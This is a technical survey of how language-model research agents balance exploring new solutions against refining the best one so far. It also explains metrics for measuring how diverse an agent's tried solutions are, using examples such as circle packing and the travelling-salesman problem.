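# Exploration and exploitation in AI research agents: how to tell whether an agent's search has become too narrow

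## How AI research agents search for solutions

An AI research agent is a software system, built around a large language model, that works on a research problem by trial and error. It proposes a solution, runs a test that returns a score, and uses the scores so far to choose its next attempt. Engineers and scientists have used such agents to train machine-learning models, work on open problems in mathematics and schedule jobs in Google's data centres. Every test takes time and computing power, so an agent can try only a limited number of ideas. It has to divide its tests between trying approaches whose value is still uncertain (exploration) and refining the approach that scores best so far (exploitation). An agent that explores too little may use most of its tests refining an early idea while a better one goes untried.

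### The loop of proposing, testing and selecting

A small example is the task of placing 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The agent usually works on a program that computes the positions and radii, and each program it submits for scoring is called a candidate. A second program, the evaluator, runs the candidate, checks that no circle overlaps another or sticks out of the square, and returns the sum of the radii.

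A simple first program might place 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and fit a 26th into a gap, for a sum of radii of about 2.54. The agent sends this program and its score to the language model and asks for an improvement. The model writes a changed program, the evaluator scores it, and the agent decides which program to build on next. This cycle repeats until the budget runs out, and one complete search is called a run. Gains are tiny near the best known score. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper on Google DeepMind's agent of that name, reports that the agent raised the best known value for a geometry problem scored by the sum of radii from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

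AI research agents can share most of their components. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, giving them all the same code editor and the same system for running experiments. The agents differed only in how they decided what to try next, which determines how broad or narrow an agent's search is.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) describes an AI research agent as a search algorithm with five parts. A fitness function estimates how good a candidate is. A selection policy picks which earlier candidates to work from. A set of operators, such as "draft", "debug" and "improve", turns those candidates into new ones, and an operator policy picks which operator to apply. A termination rule determines when the run ends. According to the paper, the balance between exploring and exploiting depends on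 the selection policy, the operators, and the memory of past attempts that the agent puts in front of the model.

Tests of candidate solutions vary widely in how much computation they need. AlphaEvolve can use on the order of 100 compute-hours to test a single candidate, while other agents work with tests that take minutes or seconds. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify Less, Evolve More* that a test in machine-learning research often means training a model, which directly limits how many alternatives an agent can explore. An agent that can run only 30 tests has to be far more selective about unproven ideas than one that can run 3,000.

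### Exploration, exploitation and the upper-confidence rule

Mathematicians have studied the dilemma between exploration and exploitation as the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must repeatedly choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) describes exploration as trying the machines to find out which is best, and exploitation as playing the one that seems to pay most. Playing only the machine with the highest average so far is risky, because a good machine may pay little on its first few pulls by chance.

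One well-known answer is the upper-confidence rule, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed. The rule gives each option a score and picks the option with the highest one:

score = mean + c·√(ln N / n)

Here the mean is the option's average result so far, n is the number of times the gambler has tried that option, N is the number of trials across all options, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as the gambler tries that option more often. The constant c sets how much the bonus counts.

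Suppose an agent has tried idea A 20 times with a mean of 0.60, and idea B twice with a mean of 0.50. Then N is 22, and ln 22 is about 3.09. With c = 0.5:

- A scores 0.60 + 0.5·√(3.09/20), or about 0.80.
- B scores 0.50 + 0.5·√(3.09/2), or about 1.12.

The agent tries B next, although B has the lower average, because two trials are weak evidence. If B keeps averaging 0.50, its bonus shrinks, and the agent switches back to A after eight more trials. With c = 0, the agent would always pick the higher average, but in this example any c above roughly 0.12 sends the next trial to B. *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a set of lecture slides by Cesa-Bianchi, gives a classic version of the rule that corresponds to c = √2 and tries every machine once before applying the formula.

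A sensible value of c also depends on the scale of the scores, as the textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* notes. In the circle task, a grid at 2.54 and a record packing at 2.6358 differ by less than 0.1, so a bonus of 0.6 would outweigh every real difference between candidates. Agents that use the rule therefore tend to rescale their scores first.

Research differs from casino gambling in two ways. A gambler wants high total winnings, but a research agent needs only one excellent candidate. A poor result uses up only one test, so the agent has reason to explore more than a gambler would. The agent also has to invent its own options, whereas the gambler starts with a fixed row of machines, and a formula can't add a bonus to an idea that the language model has never proposed.

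The grid program is a local optimum if no small change raises its score but a better solution exists elsewhere. To reach a better packing, an agent has to make a large change, or accept a worse candidate for a while and develop it. Premature convergence happens when a search settles on or near a local optimum while it still has budget left to look elsewhere.

### Greedy search

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small public code project, uses a very simple selection rule. A coding agent edits a single file that trains a small language model, runs the training for exactly five minutes, and checks how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and discards it otherwise, then tries another. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

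In greedy hill-climbing, an agent keeps only the current best program from step to step and replaces it only if a change scores strictly higher. Both Zou and colleagues and Bai and colleagues describe this rule. In one early run, charted in Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments, including a halved batch size and several new learning rates.

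In the circle task, the greedy rule can reject a method that would have ended up better. Suppose the best candidate so far is a heavily tuned grid that scores 2.60, and the model proposes an entirely different method that scores 2.50 at first but would reach 2.63 after three rounds of refinement. The greedy rule rejects it at 2.50 and goes back to the grid. A new approach can replace the old one only if its first version beats the old one's tuned version, which gets harder the longer the agent has been tuning. The selection rule adds no exploration, so any exploration has to come from the language model, when it happens to propose something bold that works on the first attempt.

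### Tree search

A tree search keeps every candidate program and records which earlier candidate each one came from, so the agent can return to an old candidate and try a different change. How much this helps depends on how the agent picks its next starting point, and tree search designs do this in quite different ways.

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe an agent for machine-learning engineering with a fixed order of priorities:

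1. If the tree has fewer initial solutions than the planned number, draft a completely new one.
2. Otherwise, if a broken program remains that has not used up its allowance of repair attempts, try to fix it.
3. Otherwise, take the best working program and improve it with exactly one change, such as a different optimizer, so that the effect of that change is measurable.

AIDE drafts several candidate programs in its first step and explores very little after that. Toledo and colleagues classify its selection policy as purely greedy because it always improves the highest-scoring candidate. Lower-scoring drafts stay in the tree, but the policy does not select them. The search moves to another branch mainly when a crashed program is repaired and then scores best. The balance between exploration and exploitation therefore depends mostly on the number of drafts, which the developer sets before the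 run.

The AI Scientist-v2, an agent meant to automate a whole research project, divides its tree search into four stages. In the version that Zou and colleagues tested, 10% of the steps go to a basic implementation, 20% to tuning numerical settings, 50% to what the developers call creative research, and 20% to ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of a solution to see which ones matter. Within each stage, the agent always expands the candidate with the best score. The model's prompt includes a running journal of successes and failures, but the journal does not affect which candidate the agent selects. The balance between exploration and exploitation is therefore set mostly by the fixed schedule, which reserves half the steps for new ideas whether or not the earlier stages went well.

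AIRA, the family of agents that Toledo and colleagues built, includes a version that applies the upper-confidence rule to a tree. The method is Monte Carlo tree search, and each round has four steps:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the agent compares the branches below it with the formula above, moves to the one with the highest score, and repeats this until it reaches a candidate with no children.
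2. Expansion. It asks the language model for several new versions of that candidate.
3. Evaluation. It scores them, after trying to repair any that crash.
4. Backup. It adds the results to the trial counts and running averages of every candidate on the path back to the root.

In the formula, N is now the number of visits to the parent and n the number of visits to the branch. A neglected branch's bonus grows as the agent visits its siblings, so the agent eventually returns to it. AIRA also rescales all scores using the lowest and highest seen so far, which deals with the problem of choosing c.

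Toledo and colleagues ran Monte Carlo tree search with AIDE's operators, setting the exploration constant c to 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The share of Kaggle data-science competitions in which the agent won a medal hardly changed. They interpret this as a sign that the operators were the bottleneck. Spreading trials over more branches helps little if the model writes much the same modifications wherever it starts.

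### Evolutionary code search

Evolutionary search works with a population of programs. It follows the decades-old method of genetic programming, which picks parents with a preference for high scores, changes them (mutation) or combines two of them (crossover), tests the offspring, and keeps the better ones. In AIRA's evolutionary version, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. In a population of two with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the weaker one therefore has a one-in-four chance of being picked, which is higher than it would have under greedy search.

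FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, brought language models into this recipe. According to Novikov and colleagues, it evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a fairly small model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and makes do with thousands of samples from stronger models. Its main cycle is short:

1. Draw a parent program from the database, along with a few other programs as "inspirations".
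2. Build a prompt that contains all of them.
3. Have the language model write a change to the parent.
4. Apply the change and run the evaluator on the result.
5. Store the new program in the database.

AlphaEvolve explores and exploits mainly in the first step, when its database hands out programs. If the database handed out only the top scorer, AlphaEvolve would be a greedy search. Novikov and colleagues say that the database combines ideas from MAP-Elites and island models, two older techniques that keep programs a plain ranking would eliminate.

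MAP-Elites is a way of organising an archive, the store of past candidates from which new attempts start. The designer picks a few features of a program other than its score and divides the range of each into bins, which produces a grid of cells. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples. A new program goes into the cell that matches its features if the cell is empty or if the program scores higher than the one already there (Peng, Lan and colleagues, *AgenticEvolve*, 2026).

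Programs compete only with others of the same type. In the circle task, a short program that scores 2.54 keeps its place even when a long one scores 2.63, because the two are in different cells. A second short program that scored 2.55 would replace the first. But the archive preserves variety only in the features its designer chose, so two programs of very different lengths may well contain the same algorithm.

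Islands divide the population into groups of programs that evolve separately. Every so often, each island sends copies of its best programs to its neighbours, a step called migration. Without islands, one strong early program can become the ancestor of nearly everything within a few generations. Islands slow this down because the program's descendants take over one island first, which gives the others time to develop something else. A very short interval between migrations turns the islands back into a single population, while a very long one leaves several small searches that don't benefit from one another's results.

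OpenEvolve is a public reimplementation of AlphaEvolve's published design. In the configuration used by Zou and colleagues, each island has a five-by-five grid, with code length on one axis and a measure of how much the program's text differs from that of other programs on the other. An island can therefore protect up to 25 programs. The islands form a ring, and each passes top programs to both neighbours. The agent chooses a parent at random from the island 20% of the time, from a list of the best programs overall 70% of the time, and by a score-weighted draw the remaining 10%. In a run of 100 steps, about 70 attempts therefore start from a program on the list of the best, which is a strong lean towards exploitation despite the system's mechanisms for maintaining diversity.

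The length of the run also matters, because a short search may end before its islands exchange any solutions. Zou and colleagues chose the population size and migration interval so that the evolutionary mechanisms would have a real effect within 100 steps. Peng and colleagues changed OpenEvolve's default settings because migration would otherwise have come too late in their runs.

In principle, greedy, tree-search and evolutionary agents differ in how long they keep developing a new solution that starts out weak to see whether it improves. Their relative performance is a separate question, and it is disputed.

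### What changes when a language model writes the variations

Older evolutionary programs changed code without regard for what it computed, for example by swapping one symbol for another, and most of the offspring were useless. Programmers could write smarter mutation rules by hand, but Novikov and colleagues note that such rules are hard to design and can miss what matters in a field. A language model can use what it has learned about programming, mathematics and the problem at hand to make changes that no handwritten rule would produce.

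A language model can also make much larger changes. AlphaEvolve normally asks the model for edits to marked passages, but it can ask for a rewrite of the entire block of code when that makes more sense. In the circle task, one call to the model could replace the grid with a numerical optimizer that moves all 26 circles at once. A program's neighbours in the search are therefore the programs that the model is likely to write when it sees that program, rather than those a few symbols away, as in blind mutation. Nobody can list these neighbours in advance. Even so, big changes often come in stages. AlphaEvolve took 15 mutations to improve its program for finding fast matrix-multiplication methods, changing the optimizer, initial values, loss function and numerical settings.

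What the model learned in training also makes it likely to propose some ideas and very unlikely to propose others. The AlphaEvolve white paper gives an illustrative example in which the model has to improve an image classifier. It proposes a bigger network and replaces the Adam optimizer with AdamW, adding weight decay to reduce overfitting. These changes are sensible and standard. A blind mutation operator wastes most of its attempts, but it has no preference for conventional ideas.

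The prompt can also bias the search. An AlphaEvolve prompt contains several earlier programs, often with their scores, and an instruction to improve on the current one. If those programs all use a grid, the model will probably write another that does. That program may score well, enter the database and appear in later prompts. The preference for high scores therefore affects the search both when the agent selects a parent and when the model reads its examples. For this reason, Toledo and colleagues restricted the memory that AIRA's model receives. When the model drafts or improves a program, its memory covers only the other children of the same parent, to encourage a proposal that differs from them. When it debugs, its memory covers the whole chain of earlier repairs, so that it does not undo and redo the same fix.

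AlphaEvolve has several other ways to keep its proposals varied. Users can have the prompt's wording vary at random, or score programs on more than one measure, since programs that excel on different measures are often built differently. The system also uses two models, the fast Gemini Flash for breadth and the more capable Gemini Pro for depth (Google DeepMind, 2025).

In some newer systems, the model also does part of the selection. In the agents of Peng and colleagues, a single conversation runs through an island's whole search, and the model summarises it when it grows too long. The model is given a list of programs from neighbouring islands, with one line for each, and decides whether to open them and build on them. No constant like c governs that decision, so finding out how such an agent divides its effort requires looking at what it did.

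### Why the best score is not enough

Researchers usually report a run's best score, sometimes with a curve of the best score so far. Neither shows how broad the search was. For example, two runs on the circle task could each test 100 candidates and reach the same best score of 2.63, even if one tested only versions of a single program that nudges circles around a grid and the other tried a dozen unrelated methods.

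The best-score curve gives limited information about exploration because it changes only when a candidate sets a new record. It leaves out the candidates the agent tried and rejected, which include most of its exploration. A plateau, a long stretch in which the best score hardly improves, is also ambiguous. The agent may be repeating itself, testing new ideas without success, or already so close to the best possible answer that little improvement remains. The last explanation is quite plausible for a packing that scores 2.635.

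Zou and colleagues found that The AI Scientist-v2 and their version of autoresearch had almost equal average improvement, but The AI Scientist-v2 made its gains late in the run and autoresearch made them early. They object that most benchmarks report only final scores, which don't show how the search progressed. Judging a search's breadth requires a trace of the run that records every candidate, its score, the prompt that produced it, and the parent it came from. One can then follow the parent links back to the starting point and see whether 100 candidates came from a dozen approaches or from one.

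## Measuring how different the tried solutions are

Parent links alone do not show how broad a search was. A chain of 100 candidates can start from a grid program and switch to an unrelated method halfway through if the model rewrites everything in one step. Two separate branches can also arrive at the same method. Counting approaches therefore requires comparing the candidates themselves, and every resulting number depends on how one defines a different solution.

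### Text, structure, method and behaviour

One can compare the text of two programs, the structure of their code, the method they use, or what they do when they run. These comparisons often disagree. In the circle task, one program might build the five-by-five grid with two loops:

```
for i in range(5):
    for j in range(5):
        circles.append((0.1 + 0.2*i, 0.1 + 0.2*j, 0.1))
```

Another might do it like this:

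```
xs = np.linspace(0.1, 0.9, 5)
grid = [(x, y, 0.1) for x in xs for y in xs]
```

The two programs share little text and have a different structure, but both place the same 25 circles by the same method.

The reverse happens in the travelling-salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Many programs build the route one city at a time, and the rule for choosing the next city may fit on one line:

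```
next_city = unvisited[np.argmin(dist[current, unvisited])]
next_city = unvisited[np.argmax(dist[current, unvisited])]
```

Two lines of code can differ by only two characters when one picks the nearest unvisited city, which is a sensible method, and the other picks the farthest, which is a terrible one. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) uses a pair like this as an example. Two standard measures of code structure gave the pair a similarity of 1.0, the value for identical programs.

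*Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (Sohail and Ali, 2025) lists edits that don't change a program's answers but make some methods of comparison count it as different. Renaming a variable changes the text but not the syntax tree, the diagram of nested operations that a compiler builds from a program. Storing a² + b² in an extra variable before comparing it with c² changes the tree as well. Writing b² + a² instead of a² + b² changes even the compiled instructions. Comparing only the answers avoids these false alarms, but then bubble sort and quicksort count as one method because both return the same sorted list. No procedure can decide for all possible programs whether two of them use the same method, so every practical measure is an approximation.

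Real searches produce such cases too. Zhang and Lu examined 30 programs for the traveling salesman problem from one evolutionary run and found two with very different code that behaved alike. One had a bug that set its estimate of future distances to zero. The other gave the distance to the next city so much weight that nothing else affected its choice. So both went to the nearest city every time. A text comparison would have counted them as two ideas.

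### Which similarity measures to trust

Researchers often compare programs by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model computes so that similar programs get similar lists. Zou and colleagues used GraphCodeBERT, a model trained on the flow of data between variables as well as on the text of programs. They chose it because renaming variables should barely change a program's embedding, while changing the flow of data should change it more. They did not repeat the analysis with a second embedding model.

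Zhang and Lu tested how well several kinds of measure distinguish between methods. They also built their own, BehaveSim, which compares the intermediate solutions that two programs produce on the same problem, such as the partial routes built by a program for the travelling salesman problem. BehaveSim aligns the two sequences, allowing for one program progressing faster than the other, and converts the remaining mismatch into a similarity score. It then averages the scores over problem instances and starting points. The table gives average similarities for four kinds of program pair, where 1 means identical.

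| Measure | Similar text, different steps, same result | Similar text, different steps and result | Different text, same steps and result | Different text and steps, same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (CrystalBLEU) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Syntax tree | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Embedding (Jina) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Embedding (Qwen3) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
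| Final output | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BehaveSim | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

A measure that recognises methods should score highest in the third column, and only BehaveSim clearly does. Both embedding models give higher similarity scores to lookalike programs with different steps than to two versions of the same algorithm. The Jina embedding's scores also fall in a very narrow range, with 0.90 for rewrites of one algorithm and 0.84 for pairs such as two unrelated sorting methods. GraphCodeBERT was not tested, so its error rate is unknown.

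The test has only 30 pairs, and its labels lean towards a strict definition of behaviour. The first column includes two matrix multiplications that differ in the order of their loops, which many programmers would call one method. In the second column, two of the three pairs are bin-packing programs with slightly different numerical settings, and BehaveSim scored them 0.90 and 0.59. A behavioural measure can therefore wrongly count retuning as a new approach. BehaveSim also works only for algorithms that build or improve a solution step by step, and somebody has to define the intermediate solutions for each task.

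Embeddings carry some information about method. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) compared automatic measures with the judgments of six language models on 100 random pairs of human-written competition programs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, an embedding model scored 0.709 and a comparison of program dependency graphs scored 0.657. The language models agreed with one another at about 0.85, and mostly disagreed about when a variation counts as a distinct algorithm. Embeddings are too unreliable to decide a single close case, but they can support a rough comparison of two large groups of candidates.

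Labels are a more readable alternative. Jangra and Muresan had a language model label each program by general approach (13 options), specific technique (64) and data structure (22). Two programs count as strongly different if their general approaches differ, and weakly different if only their data structures do. A developer working on the circle task could write a similar list of labels, such as "fixed grid", "numerical optimizer" and "random placement with repair".

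Judging every pair with a language model gets expensive, since 100 candidates make 4,950 pairs. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes an evolutionary code-search system that uses a cheaper procedure. The system embeds each new program and compares it with stored ones, and it asks a language model whether the program is meaningfully new only if the highest similarity exceeds a threshold. This catches reworded copies, but two very different implementations of the grid could both pass as new, because their embeddings may never be similar enough to trigger the language model check.

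### Spread and reach

Once every candidate has an embedding, a run becomes a cloud of points, and its size is easy to measure. Zou and colleagues define two distances:

spread = (1/n)·Σ‖eₜ − ē‖

reach = max‖eₜ − e₀‖

Here eₜ is the embedding of the candidate at step t, n is the number of valid candidates, ē is the average of their embeddings, e₀ is the embedding of the starting program, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. Spread is the average distance between the candidates' embeddings and ē. Reach is the distance from the starting program's embedding to that of the farthest candidate.

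Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and the starting program is at (0, 0). One run tries candidates at (10, 0), (12, 0), (11, 1) and (11, −1). Its reach is 12, but its spread is only 1, because it moved to a distant region and stayed there. Another run tries (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). Its reach and spread are both 3, because it looked in four directions but didn't go far in any of them.

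A single odd candidate can determine the reach of a whole run, even if the agent dropped that idea immediately. Spread can be large even when a run contains only two ideas, if the candidates form two tight clusters of near-copies that are far apart. The average distance between all pairs of candidates, another popular measure, has the same problem.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an evolutionary search over harnesses, the programs that surround a language model and supply its tools, prompts and work plan. Almost every one of the 137 harnesses collected from 34 runs had a near-copy in the collection, partly because the collection included the intermediate steps of multi-step edits. The average distance from a harness to its nearest neighbour was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance between two harnesses was 0.345, which on its own would suggest healthy variety.

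Program length can also distort these distances. Zou and colleagues split a long codebase into chunks and add up the chunks' embeddings, so an agent may move far from the starting point merely by adding a lot of code. *Harmony Harness* reports a similar effect for measures that compare sets of code fragments, where adding one large file moves a program further than rewriting its main loop.

### Effective dimension

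A cloud of points can be long and thin or round. To tell these apart, one computes the variance of the embeddings along a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that the first captures as much variation as possible, the second as much of the remainder as possible, and so on. These variances are the eigenvalues λ of the embeddings' covariance matrix, and they give the effective dimension:

effective dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

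Eigenvalues of 9, 1 and 0 give 10²/(81 + 1), or about 1.22. Nearly all the variation lies along one line, which could happen if the agent kept making the same kind of change. Eigenvalues of 4, 3 and 3 give 10²/(16 + 9 + 9), or about 2.94, because the candidates vary almost equally in three directions.

The formula ignores scale. Eigenvalues of 0.09, 0.01 and 0 also give 1.22, and tiny random edits in every direction produce a high effective dimension without any new method. The agents that Zou and colleagues tested show how much this matters. OpenEvolve had the highest average effective dimension of the six, 3.72, and the shortest reach, 42. The AI Scientist-v2 had the lowest effective dimension, 1.45, and the longest reach, 140. Either agent could look like the broadest or the narrowest of the group, depending on the measure. (Reach went with slightly better results in that study, and effective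 dimension with slightly worse ones.)

### Counting families of solutions

Most people who ask how broad a search was want to know how many approaches the agent tried. One way to measure this is to cluster the embeddings and count the clusters. Zou and colleagues merge candidates whose embeddings point in almost the same direction, with a cosine distance cut-off of 0.015, then divide the number of clusters by the number of valid candidates. OpenEvolve again scored highest, at 0.080, compared with 0.034 for their version of autoresearch. In a run of 100 steps, that is roughly seven clusters compared with three.

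The number of distinct solutions depends largely on the distance threshold. *Harmony Harness* reports 112 distinct solutions among its 137 programs with a threshold of 0.001, 30 with 0.01, and 9 with 0.05. The count also depends on how distance is measured. In a later collection of 233 programs, with the threshold at 0.001, two text-based distances gave 209 and 214 distinct solutions, while a distance between syntax trees gave 70. Most of the extra solutions in the text-based counts came from rewording, especially of prompts inside the code.

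The rule for joining a cluster also affects the result. *Harmony Harness* puts two programs in the same cluster if a chain of close neighbours connects them, so the programs at either end of the chain may be quite different. *HSEvo* (Pham, Doan and Huynh, 2024) lets a program join a cluster only if it is similar enough to every member. This prevents chains, but the procedure takes programs one at a time, so their order can change the clusters.

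A plain count also leaves out how the agent divided its attempts. Shannon entropy takes this into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ·ln pᵢ

Here, pᵢ is the share of candidates in family i. Raising e to the power of the entropy H gives the effective number of families, which is the number of equally large families that would have the same entropy.

If seven of ten candidates from the circle task use a grid, one uses a spiral, one uses random placement and one uses a numerical optimizer, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.25 + 3 × 0.23, or about 0.94, and the effective number of families is 2.56. If five candidates use a grid and five use an optimizer, the entropy is 0.69 and the effective number is 2.0.

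By this measure the 7-1-1-1 run is broader, although it used 70% of its tests on one approach and tried each of the others only once. The measure may therefore mislead someone who wants to know whether an agent tested its alternatives adequately. Reporting the largest family's share alongside the entropy, 70% against 50% here, shows the difference.

Entropy also takes the families as given and treats them all as equally different. Three slightly rotated grids, if they count as three families, contribute as much entropy as a grid, a spiral and an optimizer. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) illustrates this with two imaginary models that have equal entropy. One writes minor variants of a single program, and the other writes programs with different underlying ideas. To distinguish such cases, the paper uses a language model to judge how similar each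 pair of programs is.

The entropy of the labels can also mislead when a candidate can have several labels at once. *Harmony Harness* used 17 labels for the parts of a harness that an edit changes, such as planning or retrying. If every edit changed all 17 parts, the entropy would be at its maximum even though all the edits had the same labels. The actual entropy was 0.934 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the labels came from keyword matching on the system's own descriptions of its edits, so an edit described as a new planning method would have received the "planning" label even if it changed only a comment.

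Pham and colleagues also proposed an entropy measure that doesn't require grouping candidates into families. It connects all the embeddings with the shortest possible network of links and computes the entropy of the links' shares of the total length. The measure is high when the candidates are evenly spaced. *SpecEvo* (2026) uses the same measure and notes two of its limits. Shrinking all the distances by the same factor leaves the score unchanged, so evenly spaced near-copies can score as high as evenly spaced, distinct methods. The maximum score also rises with the number of candidates, so a small archive's score can't be compared with a large one's.

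### The Vendi score

The Vendi score avoids sharp boundaries between families by using degrees of similarity. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a table K that contains the similarity of every pair of items, with 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. They divide the table by the number of items n, compute its eigenvalues λ, and apply the entropy formula to them:

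Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ·ln λᵢ)

The score ranges from 1, if all candidates are identical, to n, if no two have anything in common. If candidates in the same family have a similarity of 1 and all others have a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues are the shares of the families. The 7-1-1-1 run then has a Vendi score of 2.56 and the 5-5 run a score of 2.0, as before.

The Vendi score falls when families overlap. Suppose a judge rates the two families in the 5-5 run as half similar, perhaps because the optimizer starts from the grid. The eigenvalues become 0.75 and 0.25, and the score falls from 2.0 to 1.75. Average pairwise difference levels off as the number of families grows, but the Vendi score does not. With two, four and eight equally large and unrelated families, the chance that two random candidates differ is 0.50, 0.75 and 0.88, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8.

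A poor similarity measure makes the Vendi score inaccurate. In Zhang and Lu's test, unrelated methods with the same output had an average similarity of 0.84 under the Jina embedding. If five candidates use one such method and five use another, the eigenvalues are 0.92 and 0.08, and the score is 1.32 instead of 2.0, so two unrelated methods would be mistaken for barely more than one idea. Scores from different embedding models are not comparable, because the score depends on how each model measures similarity.

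*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of versions that weight rare items differently. Low-order versions give them more weight, and the infinite-order version is the most sensitive to duplicates. The infinite-order version equals 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, which gives 1/0.7, or 1.43, for the 7-1-1-1 run and 2.0 for the 5-5 run. This reverses the standard score's ranking of the two runs. The infinite-order version is probably better than the standard one for telling whether an agent is stuck on one idea.

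### The share of archive cells filled

Agents with a MAP-Elites archive already sort their candidates into a grid, so a further measure comes almost free:

coverage = filled cells / all cells

If a run has filled 15 of the 25 cells on one of OpenEvolve's islands, its coverage is 0.6. Friedman and Dieng point out that this approach requires choosing a bin size. The choice of features matters just as much. For example, a circle-packing program padded with extra lines can fill a new cell on OpenEvolve's code-length axis.

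Coverage also cannot fall during a run, because a filled cell never becomes empty. An agent that explores for 30 steps and then spends 70 steps on one program ends with the coverage it had at step 30. This narrowing is visible in the number of newly filled cells in each stretch of the run and in how recent attempts are distributed over the cells.

### Behaviour measures in a study of six LLaMEA variants

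Van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*, measured a search by how its candidates behaved. Their agent, LLaMEA, uses a language model to write and revise candidate optimizers, which are programs that look for the lowest point of a mathematical function. They compared six variants of LLaMEA on ten functions of five variables, with five runs per variant and 100 candidates per run, and recorded every point that each optimizer sampled.

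From these records they computed about a dozen measures. One is the average distance from a sampled point to its nearest neighbour, which they interpret as the optimizer's step size. Another is an exploration percentage, which divides the average distance between the points in one stretch of the record by the expected distance between random points. That expected distance is about w·√(d/6) for d variables with a range of width w. Here there were five variables, each running from −5 to 5, so it is 10·√(5/6), or about 9.1. A stretch with an average distance of 1.8 counts as roughly 20% exploration.

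The best optimizers took small steps and had fairly low exploration percentages. This finding describes how a good optimizer samples a function, not how LLaMEA should search for optimizers. An agent could find many optimizers with these traits, whether they used unrelated methods or were all copies of one optimizer.

To trace LLaMEA's search, van Stein and colleagues described each optimizer by five of the measures: exploration percentage, speed of convergence, average improvement, success rate and longest streak without improvement. They divided this five-dimensional space into boxes and drew a search trajectory network, in which each visited box is a node and each move from one optimizer to the next is a link. The number of nodes shows how many kinds of behaviour the search tried, and the visits to each node show how often it returned to the same kind.

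With boxes 0.01 wide, most runs appeared as separate networks with nothing in common. For most variants, widening the boxes to 0.1 merged the runs into one connected network. At this larger size, the variant that always asked for a completely new algorithm had the largest network, and the best-performing variant had the most compact one.

That best variant searched greedily, with a single program at a time, and used two prompts, one to refine and simplify the current algorithm and one to invent an algorithm unlike those tried before. The researchers attribute its success to a balance of exploration and exploitation. But the same two prompts did worse in a variant that kept four programs, produced twelve new ones per round and discarded the old ones. That variant sometimes lost its best program, and its limit of 100 candidates allowed only about eight rounds of selection. The evidence therefore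 supports using the two prompts with a rule that always keeps the best program, but doesn't show that they would help under every selection rule. The study used five runs per variant, one language model and small test problems, and van Stein and colleagues advise caution.

### A practical minimum

Some false variety disappears with simple cleaning. Both Pham and colleagues and *SpecEvo* remove comments and documentation and put the code into a standard format before they embed it. After that, a small set of measures covers most of the weaknesses above:

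- the share of candidates in the largest family and the effective number of families, with families defined by method labels
- the reach and the average distance to the nearest neighbour, computed from embeddings
- the Vendi score from the same embeddings, as a check on whether the labels split one idea into several or lump several together.

Reading 20 or 30 pairs of candidates by hand, including some that are very close in the embedding and some that are far apart, is a good way to check the distances. If the closest pairs often contain different methods, the distances are of little use on that task. When programs produce intermediate solutions that are easy to record, comparing the programs' behaviour is a better choice than using a second embedding model.

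Comparing code distances with score distances can't replace this check. *Harmony Harness* found a correlation of only 0.03 between how far apart two programs were in code and how far apart they were in scores. This may well be a weakness of code distances, which is how the paper treats it, but unrelated methods can also score alike, and only 31 of the 137 programs had scores.

The measures should cover equal numbers of candidates at regular points of the run, for example the latest 20 candidates at steps 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. A total over the whole run can hide late narrowing, as coverage does. Crashed candidates need a separate count, because an agent may have tried several bold ideas that never ran. Comparing everything the agent tried with what it kept is also useful. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the average embedding distance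 both for all stored programs and for the best 100. If the distance is high for all stored programs but low for the best 100, the agent proposes a variety of programs and its selection rule favours one kind. For agents with islands, Zhang and Lu measure distances within and between islands, which shows whether the islands have become copies of each other.

*Harmony Harness* recommends logging such numbers after every generation but not using them to select programs, because random rewriting would raise them. The paper also states that it has no reference value for judging whether its own numbers are high or low. An effective number of 2.5 families is hard to interpret unless we know what the same model would produce without any search.

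To get that reference, one can give the model the agent's first prompt 20 times, with no history, and compute the same measures on the 20 independent answers. Jangra and Muresan drew 50 independent solutions per problem from each of 24 models for 1,000 programming problems. The most varied model had an average Vendi score of 4.84, while human solutions to the same problems scored 14.27, although there were typically only about 25 per problem. So low variety in an agent's run may come from the model rather than the search. The agent's solutions and the independent samples must also be equal in number, because larger samples tend to have higher Vendi scores.

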